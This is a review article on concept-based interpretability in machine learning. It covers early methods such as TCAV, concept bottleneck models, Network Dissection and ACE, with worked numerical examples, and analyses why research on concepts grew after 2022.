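# The growth of concept-based interpretability research since 2022

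## The first concept-based methods, 2017–2021

Concept-based interpretability is a branch of machine learning research that explains what a neural network does in terms of concepts. A concept is a property of an input that people can understand, such as "has a striped chest" for a picture of a bird or "sarcastic" for a sentence. A concept-based explanation of why a photograph was classified as "zebra" refers to stripes, whereas older techniques refer to pixels or single units inside the network. Researchers use the term loosely. The survey *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2025) counts colours, clusters of similar images and phrases from written descriptions all as concepts.

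Research on concept-based interpretability has grown quickly since 2022, and most of the newer work builds on a few methods from 2017 to 2020. From the start, researchers have asked how to find the right concepts and whether concept-based explanations match what the network computes.

### Activations, heat maps and attributes

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which computes a new list of numbers from the previous layer's list. The list a layer computes for a given input is its activation for that input. An image classifier ends in one number per class, called the logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability for that class. Training adjusts the network until its final answers are right, but nobody chooses what the numbers in the middle layers stand for, and a single layer can have thousands of them, all unlabeled. An activation can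 be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension per number.

Before concept methods, the usual explanation of an image classifier was a saliency map, a heat map of the pixels that most influenced the answer. A common method takes the gradient of the class's logit with respect to each pixel, which measures how fast the logit would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. Such a map may show that the pixels around a cat's ears mattered in one photograph, but to learn whether ears matter for cats in general, someone would have to go through the maps one by one and guess. Scores for individual pixels don't directly answer the questions people really want to ask. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives examples, such as whether the concept "glass" or the concept "paper" mattered to a prediction, and which mattered more.

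Researchers also doubted the maps themselves. Poeta and colleagues list experiments in which gradient-based explanations stayed the same after researchers randomly scrambled the network's weights, and others in which simple changes to the data made the explanations misleading without affecting the prediction.

A heat map is a post-hoc explanation: someone applies it to a model after training, without changing the model. The alternative is a model that is interpretable by design, such as a short decision tree. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) describe the choice in practical terms. A model that is interpretable by design provides its own explanation, but a team that already has an accurate network may not want to replace it. A post-hoc method lets the team keep its network but may misdescribe it. The distinction is less sharp in concept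 research than elsewhere, because the "by design" models are also deep networks, with one layer whose values stand for named concepts.

The idea of such a layer predates the deep learning boom. In 2009 three groups working on computer vision based recognition on named properties, which they called attributes. In *Describing Objects by their Attributes*, Farhadi, Endres and colleagues (2009) wanted systems that could report a "spotty dog" and describe an unfamiliar thing as hairy and four-legged. In *Learning to Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer*, Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009) used attributes to recognise animals for which the system had no training pictures. The system learned to detect properties such as shape and colour on other images, then matched them against a written profile of the new animal. Their dataset had over 30,000 images of 50 kinds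 of animal and a table of 85 attributes.

Kumar, Berg and colleagues (2009), in *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification*, trained 65 classifiers for traits such as "eyeglasses" and "mustache". A final classifier compared the trait scores of two photographs to decide whether they showed the same person. This cut the error rate on a standard face benchmark by 23.92 percent compared with the best earlier method. Labelling was the main constraint, since each trait needed at least 1,000 labelled faces. The group bought more than 125,000 confirmed labels from online workers in a month, for under $5,000.

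Networks trained end to end, from pixels to answer, soon became more accurate than these systems. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) say this led to the common belief that a model has to give up accuracy to work with human concepts. Researchers kept using attributes mainly for problems with very few training examples.

### Testing a trained network for a concept

Kim and colleagues reintroduced concepts as a post-hoc tool. Their method, testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), measures, for example, how sensitive a network's "zebra" output is to stripes. The network needs no retraining, and the concept need not be one of its classes. The user defines the concept with example pictures, so "striped" means whatever the chosen pictures of striped things have in common.

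The user collects two sets of images, one showing a concept, such as stripes, and one picked at random, then runs both through the network and records the activations at one chosen layer. Next, the user trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations with a hyperplane, the equivalent of a flat plane in a space that can have thousands of dimensions. The concept direction is at right angles to this boundary and points to the striped side. Moving an activation in that direction brings it closer to the activations for striped things. *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024) traces essentially all later post-hoc methods that start from predefined concepts to linear models of this sort.

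So far the user has learned only that the layer holds information about stripes. Whether the zebra output depends on that information is a further matter, and here TCAV uses a directional derivative. Take a zebra picture with activation *a*, and write *h(a)* for the zebra logit that the remaining layers compute from it. Push *a* a tiny distance ε along the concept direction *v*, which has length 1, and measure how fast the logit changes:

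S = [h(a + εv) − h(a)] / ε, as ε shrinks to zero, which equals ∇h(a) · v

The gradient ∇h(a) gives the rate at which the logit changes with each number in the activation, and its dot product with *v*, S, gives the rate of change along the concept direction. If S is positive, moving the activation slightly in the "striped" direction raises the zebra logit for this picture. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra pictures with a positive S.

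In a toy layer with only two numbers, the concept direction might be (0.6, 0.8), and five zebra pictures might have the gradients (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 1), (1, −1) and (2, 1). The dot products are then 0.6, 0.8, 0.2, −0.2 and 2.0. Four of the five are positive, so the score is 4/5, or 0.8. The score depends only on the signs, so the picture with 2.0 counts the same as the picture with 0.2, and the score would still be 0.8 if the fourth dot product were −20. Kim and colleagues note that a different measure could take size into account.

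A linear classifier will find some boundary between almost any two sets of pictures, even two random ones, and the normal to that boundary will give a direction whether or not the pictures share a concept. Kim and colleagues therefore train the linear classifier many times, typically 500, against different random images, and run a t-test on the resulting scores. They discard the concept if the average does not differ significantly from 0.5, the score expected from a direction unrelated to the class. In one layer of an image classifier, "dotted" got a high score for zebras but failed this test. The test reduces the risk of sampling flukes, but it is a poor guide to how much a concept matters, because with 500 repetitions even a small, consistent departure from 0.5 will pass.

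On two widely used image classifiers, GoogLeNet and Inception V3, many of the results were as hoped. For example, red mattered for fire engines and stripes for zebras. Less comfortably, the concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", and the class "ping-pong ball" was sensitive to race, though nobody had trained either network on such categories. For "dumbbell", the important concept was arms, presumably because photographs of dumbbells often show someone holding them. The dumbbell result required only 30 pictures per concept from an image search.

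Because plausible findings do not prove that a method is right, Kim and colleagues also tested TCAV on a case where they knew roughly what the answer should be. They wrote captions onto pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks on versions of the data with different rates of wrong captions. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions to see whether each one relied on the picture or the caption. The networks classified cabs mainly from the picture, however often the captions were wrong, but for cucumbers, what they relied on varied from network to network. TCAV scores closely matched these results.

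Fifty online workers used heat maps of the same networks to judge whether the picture or the caption mattered more. They were right 52 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent, and they were very confident about as often when wrong as when right. The comparison counts heavily against showing people heat maps. It gives narrower support for TCAV, because a picture and a caption are about as different as two concepts can be, and the experiment doesn't show how well TCAV handles concepts that resemble each other or usually appear together.

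In the most telling use of TCAV, Kim and colleagues applied it to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4 using photographs of the retina. For grade 4, the concepts a doctor would use scored high. For grade 1, a type of aneurysm that belongs to a higher grade also scored fairly high, and the network often mistook grade 1 for grade 2. TCAV helped the doctor they consulted locate this fault. She said she would like to tell the model to give the aneurysms less weight, but TCAV gave her no way to do that.

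### Building the concepts in

Koh and colleagues offered a network that an expert could correct. Their concept bottleneck model (CBM) splits the work in two. An encoder, *g*, turns the input *x* into a list of concept scores, one number for each named concept. A predictor, *f*, turns those scores into the output *y*:

y = f(g(x))

The predictor receives only the concept scores, which is why they are called a bottleneck. Researchers can turn almost any network into a CBM by resizing one layer to exactly one unit per concept and adding a term to the training loss that pulls each unit towards its concept's label. Every training example then needs concept labels as well as the right answer, but new inputs need neither.

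A CBM is trained by minimising two losses, numbers that grow with the model's mistakes. The concept loss measures how far the concept scores are from the concept labels, and the task loss how far the final output is from the right answer. Koh and colleagues combined the two losses in three ways.

- In *independent* training, the encoder learns to predict the concept labels, and the predictor learns separately, from the true labels. The two meet only afterwards, when the predictor has to work with the encoder's imperfect scores for the first time.
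- In *sequential* training, the encoder learns first, and the predictor then learns from the encoder's scores, errors included.
- In *joint* training, both learn at once by minimising the task loss plus λ times the concept loss. The number λ sets how much the concepts count. As λ goes to zero the model turns into an ordinary network, and a very large λ gives sequential training.

Koh and colleagues tested these on two datasets. CUB, short for Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011, has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, each labeled with 312 yes-or-no attributes, and has since become the field's most common test. The labels came from online workers who were not birders and could disagree about whether a belly was red or reddish-brown. Koh and colleagues therefore applied the majority label to every bird of a species. If more than half of the crows in the data were labeled as having black wings,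 all crows were. They then kept the 112 attributes present in at least 10 species. The second dataset has 36,369 observations of knees from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a study of people who have knee arthritis or are at high risk of it. The output is a severity grade from 0 to 3, and the ten concepts are signs such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space.

| Model | Species error (CUB) | Attribute error (CUB) | Grade error (knees) | Concept error (knees) |
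|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent CBM | 24.0% | 3.4% | 0.435 | 0.529 |
| Sequential CBM | 24.3% | 3.4% | 0.418 | 0.527 |
| Joint CBM | 19.9% | 3.1% | 0.418 | 0.543 |
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 9.3% | 0.441 | 0.680 |

The knee errors are root mean square errors, roughly how far off a typical prediction is. An ordinary network doesn't output concept scores, so for the last row Koh and colleagues trained linear classifiers or regressions on its activations, much as TCAV does, and measured how well these predicted the concepts.

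"Concept Bottleneck Models" describes its models as comparable to the ordinary network. That is fair, even modest, for the knee task, where all three CBMs had slightly lower errors and the sequential one needed only about a quarter of the data to match the ordinary network. It is a little generous for the bird task, where the joint model was 2.4 percentage points less accurate and the other two were more than 6 points less accurate. The knee task also suits the method unusually well because radiologists assign the grade from these same signs. The concepts are therefore sufficient almost by definition, and few tasks come with such a list.

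In the concept columns, linear classifiers on the ordinary network got 9.3 percent of bird attributes wrong, against about 3 percent for the CBMs. Their F1 score, which gives no credit for correctly reporting an attribute as absent, was 0.77, against 0.92 for the CBMs. This matters for post-hoc work because a network trained only on species names evidently does not learn every attribute a birder would use, or does not learn them all in a form that a linear classifier can recover.

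What the CBM adds to all of this is the intervention: a person changes a concept score by hand, and the model recomputes its output. An invented example shows the mechanics. Suppose that a predictor for one species of bird uses two concepts and computes

logit = 3 × striped + 1 × white throat − 2

For one photograph, the encoder gives "striped" a score of 0.2 and "white throat" a score of 0.9. The logit is 0.6 + 0.9 − 2 = −0.5, which the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−logit), converts to a probability of 0.38, so the model predicts that the bird is not this species. A birder sees clear stripes that the encoder missed and sets "striped" to 1. The logit becomes 3 + 0.9 − 2 = 1.9, the probability rises to 0.87, and the model now predicts that the bird is this species. Changing a score in this way also helps explain the new prediction, because it shows that the model would have classified the bird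 as another species if it had not been striped.

Koh and colleagues used the true labels to simulate the expert's corrections. In the knee task, correcting only two concepts reduced the grade error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. In the bird task, they corrected related attributes together, such as all the wing colours. Accuracy also rose substantially, but only after they had corrected several groups. They chose the groups in random order, so many of the corrections were probably irrelevant to the bird being classified.

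Independent training, which had looked weak in the table, responded best to corrections. Its predictor had learned from true concept labels, which are what an intervention supplies. The choice of λ mattered even more. When Koh and colleagues set it to 0.01 for the knee model, giving the concepts little weight in training, replacing the model's concept scores with the true values made its predictions slightly worse. The scores had drifted away from the concepts they were named after. Koh and colleagues were also puzzled that replacing the knee model's small three-layer predictor with a single linear layer made interventions less effective, though accuracy before intervention was about the same. That is awkward for the approach, because a linear predictor is the easiest for a person to read.

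The simulated expert never makes mistakes, and the bird results have a larger weakness that makes them less trustworthy than the knee results. The majority vote gives every bird of a species the same attributes, as *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) also points out, whereas two knees with the same grade can show different signs. Correcting a bird's attributes therefore means copying them from a profile of its species, and a nearly complete profile almost gives away the species. Koh and colleagues reduced this problem by using only attributes visible in the photograph, but they still call the bird results optimistic.

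Concept Bottleneck Models also tested whether concepts protect a model against misleading backgrounds. The researchers cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted each species onto its own type of scene, then reshuffled the scenes for the test, so that robins pictured against the sky in training might appear on grassy plains. The ordinary network misidentified the species 62.7 percent of the time, and the CBMs 48 to 50 percent. An attribute such as "black wing" belongs to many species and so appears against many backgrounds, which makes it hard to predict from the background. A different set of concepts, or a different kind of change between training and test images, might not have given this protection.

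### Concepts nobody asked for

TCAV and the CBM both depend on someone thinking of the concept first. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) had tried to get around this by assembling a very large set of labelled concepts and checking every unit of a network against all of them. Their dataset, Broden (for "broadly and densely labeled"), merges five earlier image collections. It holds 1,197 concepts according to *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer account of the same work, and over 60,000 images according to *Interpretable Neural Network Decoupling* (2019). The concepts range from colours, textures and materials to object parts, objects and whole scenes, most of them marked pixel by pixel.

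For each unit, Bau and colleagues found the places in the images where it was most active (the top 0.5 percent of its values) and compared them with the pixels marked for each concept. They measured the match by dividing the area where the two overlapped by the total area they covered. A unit counted as a detector for a concept if this ratio exceeded 0.04. This is a low threshold, but the ranking of networks stayed the same at other thresholds. In the last convolutional layer of a network trained to recognise places, human raters accepted 71 percent of the labels for units that people could interpret, compared with 91 percent of labels written by humans. In the first layer, they accepted 37 percent, compared with 82 percent of the human labels.

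In another experiment, Bau and colleagues randomly rotated the activation space of a 256-unit layer, so that each new unit became a blend of all the old ones. The next layer can undo a rotation exactly, so the network's predictions need not change. But the number of distinct concepts that matched a single unit fell by 80 percent, so individual units do mean more than random directions, contrary to what earlier work had suggested. The rotation preserves all the information, however, and a linear classifier could still recover it. This is a good reason to search for concept directions, as TCAV does, rather than only examining single units.

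Broden covers only 1,197 concepts, and a unit that responds to something outside that list scores badly even if its meaning is clear. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced ACE (automated concept-based explanation), which needs no predefined list. It takes a trained classifier and a few dozen pictures of one class, and returns groups of image fragments that seem to belong together.

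For ACE, Ghorbani and colleagues took 50 pictures per class and segmented each one three times, into 15, 50 and 80 pieces, so that small segments could capture textures and large ones whole objects. They enlarged every segment to the size of a normal input, ran it through the network and recorded its activation at a late layer. The method relies on the fact that segments with nearby activations tend to look alike to people. They used k-means clustering to sort the segments of each class into 25 groups, then kept the 40 segments closest to each group's centre and dropped the rest as outliers. They also dropped whole groups that were too small or came from only one or a few pictures, such as a patch of grass cut into many pieces. Each remaining group served as the example images for a concept, and they used TCAV to score the concept's importance. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022), a review,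 treats the centres of the groups as concept directions. On that view, ACE is an early and crude form of dictionary learning, which writes each activation as a weighted sum of a few learned directions.

The groups made sense to people. Thirty participants picked the odd one out of six images correctly 99 percent of the time with ACE's groups and 97 percent of the time with hand-labelled concepts from Broden. They agreed less on what to call the groups, and on average 56 percent chose the most common word for a group or a synonym of it.

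The groups could also be surprising. For "police van", the network relied heavily on the tyres and the police lettering but little on the asphalt. For "basketball", the most important concept was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues checked 50 of the training pictures and found a jersey in 48. Someone using TCAV alone would probably not have tested for jerseys, which is the best argument for deriving the concepts from the data.

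"Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations" tested whether the important concepts drove the network's answers by removing them from 1,000 test images. Without the top five concepts, the network misclassified over 80 percent of the images it had previously got right. When shown only those five, it recovered about 80 percent of its original accuracy. In another test, fragments of a class's four most important concepts were pasted at random onto a blank picture. For 20 of the 100 classes, the network still named the right class more than 80 percent of the time; for example, it recognized "zebra" from jumbled pieces of zebra skin. These tests are stronger evidence than a TCAV score that the network uses the concepts, because they changed its inputs. However, pictures with holes are unlike anything in the training data, so the holes may have caused some of the errors.

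ACE had clear limits, most of which Ghorbani and colleagues acknowledged. It sometimes returned incoherent groups, though never among the five most important for a class. It split what a person would call one concept into several, such as sea into wavy, calm and shiny sea. It also found only concepts that occupy a patch of pixels, so it could not find "symmetrical" or "crowded".

### Labels, accuracy and proof of use

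Labelling was the most immediate obstacle. With 312 attributes for each of 11,788 photographs, CUB contains nearly 3.7 million yes-or-no judgements, and it covers only birds. In *What's in the Bottle?*, a survey of CBMs, Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) observe that early work assumed fully labelled data, which is rarely available in practice. Even in medicine, labels can be incomplete. For the knee data, radiologists had recorded most of the signs only for patients with clear arthritis in at least one knee at some point, so Koh and colleagues had to enter zeros for everyone else and merge the two lowest grades. TCAV needs only a few dozen pictures per concept, but somebody still has to choose the concepts. ACE needs no labels to start with, but a person has to work out afterwards what each group represents.

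Accuracy was harder to determine because it depends on the list of concepts. A bottleneck does not reduce accuracy if the concepts contain everything in the input that bears on the answer. If they do not, the model must either lose accuracy or get the missing information past the bottleneck. Koh and colleagues considered an open side channel, a direct path from the input to the output alongside the concepts. This would recover the accuracy but undermine the interventions, because the side channel could still respond to a bird's stripes after a birder set "striped" to zero.

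Koh and colleagues argue that a linear classifier on a network's activations cannot show whether the network uses a concept. Such a classifier may detect a narrow joint space very well, but nobody knows how to change the activations so as to alter that concept alone, which makes it hard to test whether the concept affected the grade. TCAV goes further by measuring how the output changes along the concept direction, but it considers only an infinitesimal change, and the direction carries whatever the example pictures share. When Kim and colleagues ranked pictures of stripes by their similarity to the concept "CEO", the top three were pinstripes. The direction had picked up the suits, so a high score for "CEO" could reflect clothing instead. Later critics of TCAV raised this point among others.

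The output of a concept bottleneck model (CBM) depends on its concept scores by design, but nothing guarantees that a score labelled "bone spur" measures bone spurs and nothing else. By 2021 researchers had begun to report leakage, in which the scores carry information beyond the named concepts and the predictor uses it.

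## Why the research grew after 2022

Two developments fit the timing of the growth better than the reasons researchers give for turning to concepts. Language models and vision-language models made concept labels easier to produce, and the success of large language models drew many researchers into studying what happens inside networks. Researchers say they had lost confidence in heat maps, had learned that a single neuron rarely stands for a single concept, and expected doctors and other experts to want models they could check and correct, but all of this was already true years before the number of papers rose sharply.

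### How much the research grew

The clearest yearly figures come from Knab and colleagues' survey of papers on concept bottleneck models (CBMs). It includes 2 papers from 2020, 2 from 2021, 6 from 2022, 11 from 2023, 33 from 2024 and 50 from 2025, about an eightfold rise between 2022 and 2025.

These figures leave out post-hoc methods such as TCAV and ACE, and they depend on which papers the surveyors chose. Two other surveys of CBMs, both from 2026, cover only 17 works and 36 works respectively. Recent papers may also be easier to find than old ones, which would exaggerate the rise.

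Scientific publishing as a whole has also grown. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that the preprint server arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Submissions grew about 10 percent a year up to 2024, but the CBM count tripled between 2023 and 2024, so the general increase explains little of the early rise.

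The overall growth in arXiv submissions may explain more of the later rise in concept bottleneck model (CBM) papers. The CBM count rose by half from 2024 to 2025, not far above the 40 percent a year by which all arXiv submissions grew from 2024 to 2026. Over those two years, submissions to arXiv's artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold, according to *AI 灌水稿激增*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026). CBM research may by then have been growing more slowly than AI research as a whole. Boboris attributes part of the increase in submissions to AI tools that make papers quicker to produce.

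*Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) gives a broader measure that includes post-hoc work. The researchers used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, taking two consecutive years of each between 2023 and 2025. About 31 percent of the papers were on concepts, more than on any other topic, and 18 percent were on heat maps and other scores for input features. The researchers checked 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 88 percent of them.

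The share of explainability papers that were about concepts did not clearly rise over this period. It went from 32 to 33 percent at NeurIPS, from 34 to 26 percent at ICML and from 28 to 34 percent at ICLR. Based on the published fractions, the number of concept papers rose from about 75 in the first year to about 117 in the second, while the number of all explainability papers rose from about 244 to about 370. Concept research was therefore growing quickly, but at about the same rate as explainability research in general.

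Concept-based research had probably gained its large share shortly before. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 312 conference papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced an explanation method. The most common type of explanation was a score for each input feature. The review had no separate category for concepts and grouped them under "prototypes" with influential training examples. The two reviews sort papers too differently for an exact comparison, but the contrast suggests that concepts went from a minor topic to a major one at some point between 2020 and 2023.

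### The case against heat maps

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo and colleagues, 2018) tests whether a heat map depends on what the network has learned. Its experiments with scrambled weights are the best-known evidence against heat maps. The researchers also trained a network on randomly shuffled labels, so that it could not learn any real connection between pictures and classes. A map that explains what a network has learned should look very different after either change.

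The plain gradient map changed when the weights were randomized, but some other maps hardly did. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients to get a sharper picture, still produced nearly the same image. Such maps can closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using any information about classes. A neat outline of a bird looks like a sensible explanation for "bird", but as Nauta and colleagues point out, a person looking at it cannot tell whether it reflects the network's reasoning or only the edges in the photograph.

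Two studies from 2022 tested whether heat maps help people. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin and colleagues asked 1,150 participants to learn from explanations how a classifier behaves and then predict its answers on new pictures. The benefit of heat maps varied widely across the three tasks, and on one they did not help at all. In *HIVE*, Sunnie Kim and colleagues ran studies with nearly 1,000 participants and found that explanations made people more inclined to trust the model's answers, including wrong ones, and did not enable them to tell right answers from wrong ones.

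*HIVE* is weaker support for concepts than it may seem, because two of the four methods it tested use prototypes, which Poeta and colleagues count as concepts. These methods explain an answer by comparing parts of the picture with typical examples from training. TCAV doesn't fully avoid the older problem either, since its score also comes from a gradient.

Many researchers who work on concepts give the limits of heat maps as their reason. In *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025) write that these maps help identify where a model attends but reveal little about what it represents. Poeta and colleagues make the same distinction and add that more reliable maps would not solve this problem.

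These statements are good evidence of motive, but they fit the timing only loosely. Heat maps barely helped people in the caption experiment that Kim and colleagues ran in 2017, and the randomisation tests followed a year later, yet the steep rise in CBM papers only began after 2022. The 2022 user studies fit the timing better, but they are unlikely to have influenced the whole field because tests with people were so rare. Only 11 percent of the papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues classified included one. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, a broader literature search from 2025, puts the figure at 0.7 percent.

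People who use explanations have not given up on the older methods either. Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. Feature scores, which include heat maps, were used in 71 percent of the projects, and concept-based explanations in 29 percent. The most common reasons for choosing a method were that it was easy to implement or well documented, and that it was popular. Only 29 percent cited rigorous research behind the method. Disappointment with heat maps seems to have affected which methods researchers develop more than which ones people use.

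### From neurons to directions

Network Dissection looked for concepts in single neurons, each of which supplies one number in a layer's activation. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things.

A made-up layer with two neurons shows how this can happen. Suppose that a striped object adds (0.6, 0.8) to the activation and a metallic object adds (0.8, −0.6). The first neuron goes up in both cases, by 0.6 for stripes and 0.8 for metal, so a high value could mean either. But the dot product of the activation with the direction (0.6, 0.8) separates them:

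- for stripes, 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1
- for metal, 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × (−0.6) = 0

The information was spread across both neurons. Rocchi and colleagues connect this to the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a network encodes many properties as directions and that each activation is a sum of a few of those directions.

The argument for treating concepts as directions gave the field its working method, but it came too early to explain the growth after 2022. TCAV was already using directions in 2017, and by September 2024 Lee and colleagues described them as standard. The argument also has little bearing on CBMs, which are trained from the start to tie each concept to its own unit, and the publication counts that rose most steeply are for CBM papers. It matters more for the later work on sparse autoencoders, which search activations for directions without using a predefined list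 of concepts.

### Experts who want to check a model

Papers on concept-based interpretability often begin by discussing medicine. Knab and colleagues start with healthcare, finance and law, and Poeta and colleagues add that regulators increasingly demand transparency. Concepts are appealing in medicine because a radiologist can dispute a score for "bone spur" more easily than a patch highlighted in red on an X-ray.

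Interest in explanations for medical AI predates 2022. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) covers 82 studies of such explanations, 80 of them from 2019 or later. Computer science outlets published 44 of the studies, interdisciplinary outlets 31 and healthcare journals only 7. The interest therefore seems to have come more from computer scientists turning to medicine than from doctors asking for explanations, although doctors may have asked in ways that journals don't record.

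Medicine also accounts for a small part of the CBM literature. At least eight of the 108 papers that Knab and colleagues list are on medical problems, including skin lesions and chest X-rays. Even if there were twice as many, most of the growth would have come from other areas.

The practitioner survey is better evidence for demand from experts in other fields than for pressure from regulation. Half of the 34 respondents had meant their explanations for experts in fields other than machine learning, so it is plausible that those experts wanted explanations in their own terms. Only 9 percent named compliance with regulations as a goal. However, most respondents worked in universities, and a survey of hospitals or banks might find more people naming compliance.

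### Concept labels become cheap

From 2023, researchers could avoid much of the hand labelling that the original CBM required. A language model can list properties that distinguish one bird from another, and a vision-language model such as CLIP, released in 2021, can score how well each phrase fits a photograph. Knab and colleagues say that these models accelerated the field by making it feasible to obtain concepts at scale.

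Their table of surveyed papers allows a test of this claim because it records where each CBM got its concepts and how it learned to detect them. The middle column below counts every paper that used a language or vision-language model for either step, even if it also used human labels.

| Year | Papers using these models for concepts | Other papers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 2023 | 5 | 6 | 11 |
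| 2024 | 16 | 17 | 33 |
| 2025 | 33 | 16 | 49 |

(The table lists one paper fewer for 2025 than the survey's chart of yearly totals.)

Papers that used these models account for 33 of the 43 additional papers between 2022 and 2025, or about three quarters. They account for all of the growth from 2022 to 2023 and from 2024 to 2025.

The exception is 2024, when the number of other papers nearly tripled, from 6 to 17. Most of those still relied on human labels, so cheap labels cannot be the direct cause. Some proposed fixes for faults in the original design, such as letting one human correction update several related concepts. By 2024 the CBM had been around long enough for its faults to be well known, which gave other researchers problems to work on. Cheap labels may have helped indirectly by making the approach more visible, though the counts cannot show this.

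They also cannot show what would have happened without the new models. By 2023 researchers were using language models for many purposes, and some of the 33 papers from 2025 might have appeared anyway with human labels. Seven of those papers used human labels alongside the models. Still, no other explanation predicts both when the growth began and which kind of paper would account for most of it.

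The new source of concepts also suited a field that already worked mainly with images. Over 80 percent of the surveyed papers use only images, so the yearly counts mostly reflect work on image classification and provide little information about concepts in text, medical records or sound.

### Looking inside language models

Only six of the 108 surveyed CBM papers use text, one from 2024 and five from 2025, and one of the six is about protein design. Judging by CBMs alone, the boom in language models would seem to have had little effect on concept research, except as a source of labels.

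Most of the work on concepts in language models happened in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out a network's computations step by step. Its share of explainability papers rose at all three conferences that Moshkovitz and colleagues examined, from 18 to 23 percent at NeurIPS, 8 to 17 percent at ICML and 20 to 30 percent at ICLR. From 2023, one of its main tools was the sparse autoencoder, which learns a large set of directions from a model's activations. Moshkovitz and colleagues count papers on sparse autoencoders as concept research, and they suspect that many of these papers also belong to mechanistic interpretability.

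The dates support this explanation for concept research as a whole, but much less for concept bottleneck models (CBMs). Lee and colleagues wrote in September 2024 that researchers had so far used sparse autoencoders to understand large language models, and suggested applying them to vision too. Knab and colleagues name only three papers that build CBMs from sparse autoencoders. The earliest is from 2024, after the number of CBM papers had begun to grow.

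In 2025, research on concepts and research on mechanistic interpretability still tended to appear at somewhat different conferences. At CVPR, a computer vision conference, 42 percent of explainability papers were on concepts and 8 percent were on mechanistic interpretability. At ACL, a language conference, the figures were 25 and 27 percent.

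## More accurate concept bottlenecks and better human correction, 2022–2025

The list of concepts limits how accurate a concept bottleneck model (CBM) can be. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that sorts clothes. If its list has the concept "top" but none that distinguishes T-shirts, pullovers and shirts, the predictor has to guess among the three, however good the encoder is.

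The design assumes that the output depends on the input only through the concepts. With input *x*, concepts *c* and output *y*, this means

P(y | x, c) = P(y | c)

Researchers call a concept list complete if someone who knew which of its concepts applied to a picture would learn nothing more about the answer by looking at the picture. Knab and colleagues note that with an incomplete list, a CBM either loses accuracy or relies on leakage.

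Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, measured how much accuracy a CBM loses when its concept list is incomplete. On the bird dataset CUB, a CBM trained with a random quarter of the 112 concepts was 56.5 percent accurate, compared with 71.0 percent for one trained with all of them. An ordinary network, which needs no concept labels, reached about 71 percent.

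### Two vectors for each concept

An ordinary CBM represents "striped" with a single number. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, replaced that number with a vector, a list of numbers with room for more detail. Their concept embedding model (CEM) works in four steps:

1. From the input, the encoder computes two vectors for each concept, c⁺ for "present" and c⁻ for "absent".
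2. A scoring function, shared by all concepts, takes both vectors and outputs *p*, the probability that the concept is present. Training pulls *p* towards the concept's label.
3. The model mixes the two vectors in proportion to that probability: c = p·c⁺ + (1 − p)·c⁻.
4. It joins the mixed vectors of all the concepts end to end and passes them to the predictor, a single linear layer.

In the CUB experiments each vector had 16 numbers, so the predictor received 1,792 numbers instead of 112.

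Suppose each vector has only two numbers, and for "striped" c⁺ is (2, 1), c⁻ is (0, −1) and *p* is 0.1. The mixed vector is 0.1 × (2, 1) + 0.9 × (0, −1) = (0.2, −0.8), which is close to c⁻, the vector for "absent". A birder who sees stripes sets *p* to 1, and the predictor receives (2, 1). To report that there are no stripes, the birder sets *p* to 0, and the predictor receives (0, −1).

For another striped bird, c⁺ might be (1.5, 3). Both vectors depend on the whole photograph, so they can include details that no listed concept covers, which lets a CEM work with an incomplete list. In an ordinary CBM, a "striped" value of 1 carries the same information for every bird.

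Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also prepared the model for corrections. During training, they randomly replaced each *p* with the true label a quarter of the time, so that the predictor regularly received pure "present" and "absent" vectors.

On CUB with the full list, the CEM identified 77.1 percent of the birds correctly, compared with 73.0 percent for the ordinary CBM and 73.4 percent for a network without concept labels. The second, harder image task had 256 classes built from eight yes-or-no attributes of celebrity faces. Only six of the attributes were supplied as concepts, so even perfect concept scores left four possible classes. The CEM reached 30.6 percent on this task, the CBM 25.1 percent and the ordinary network 26.8 percent.

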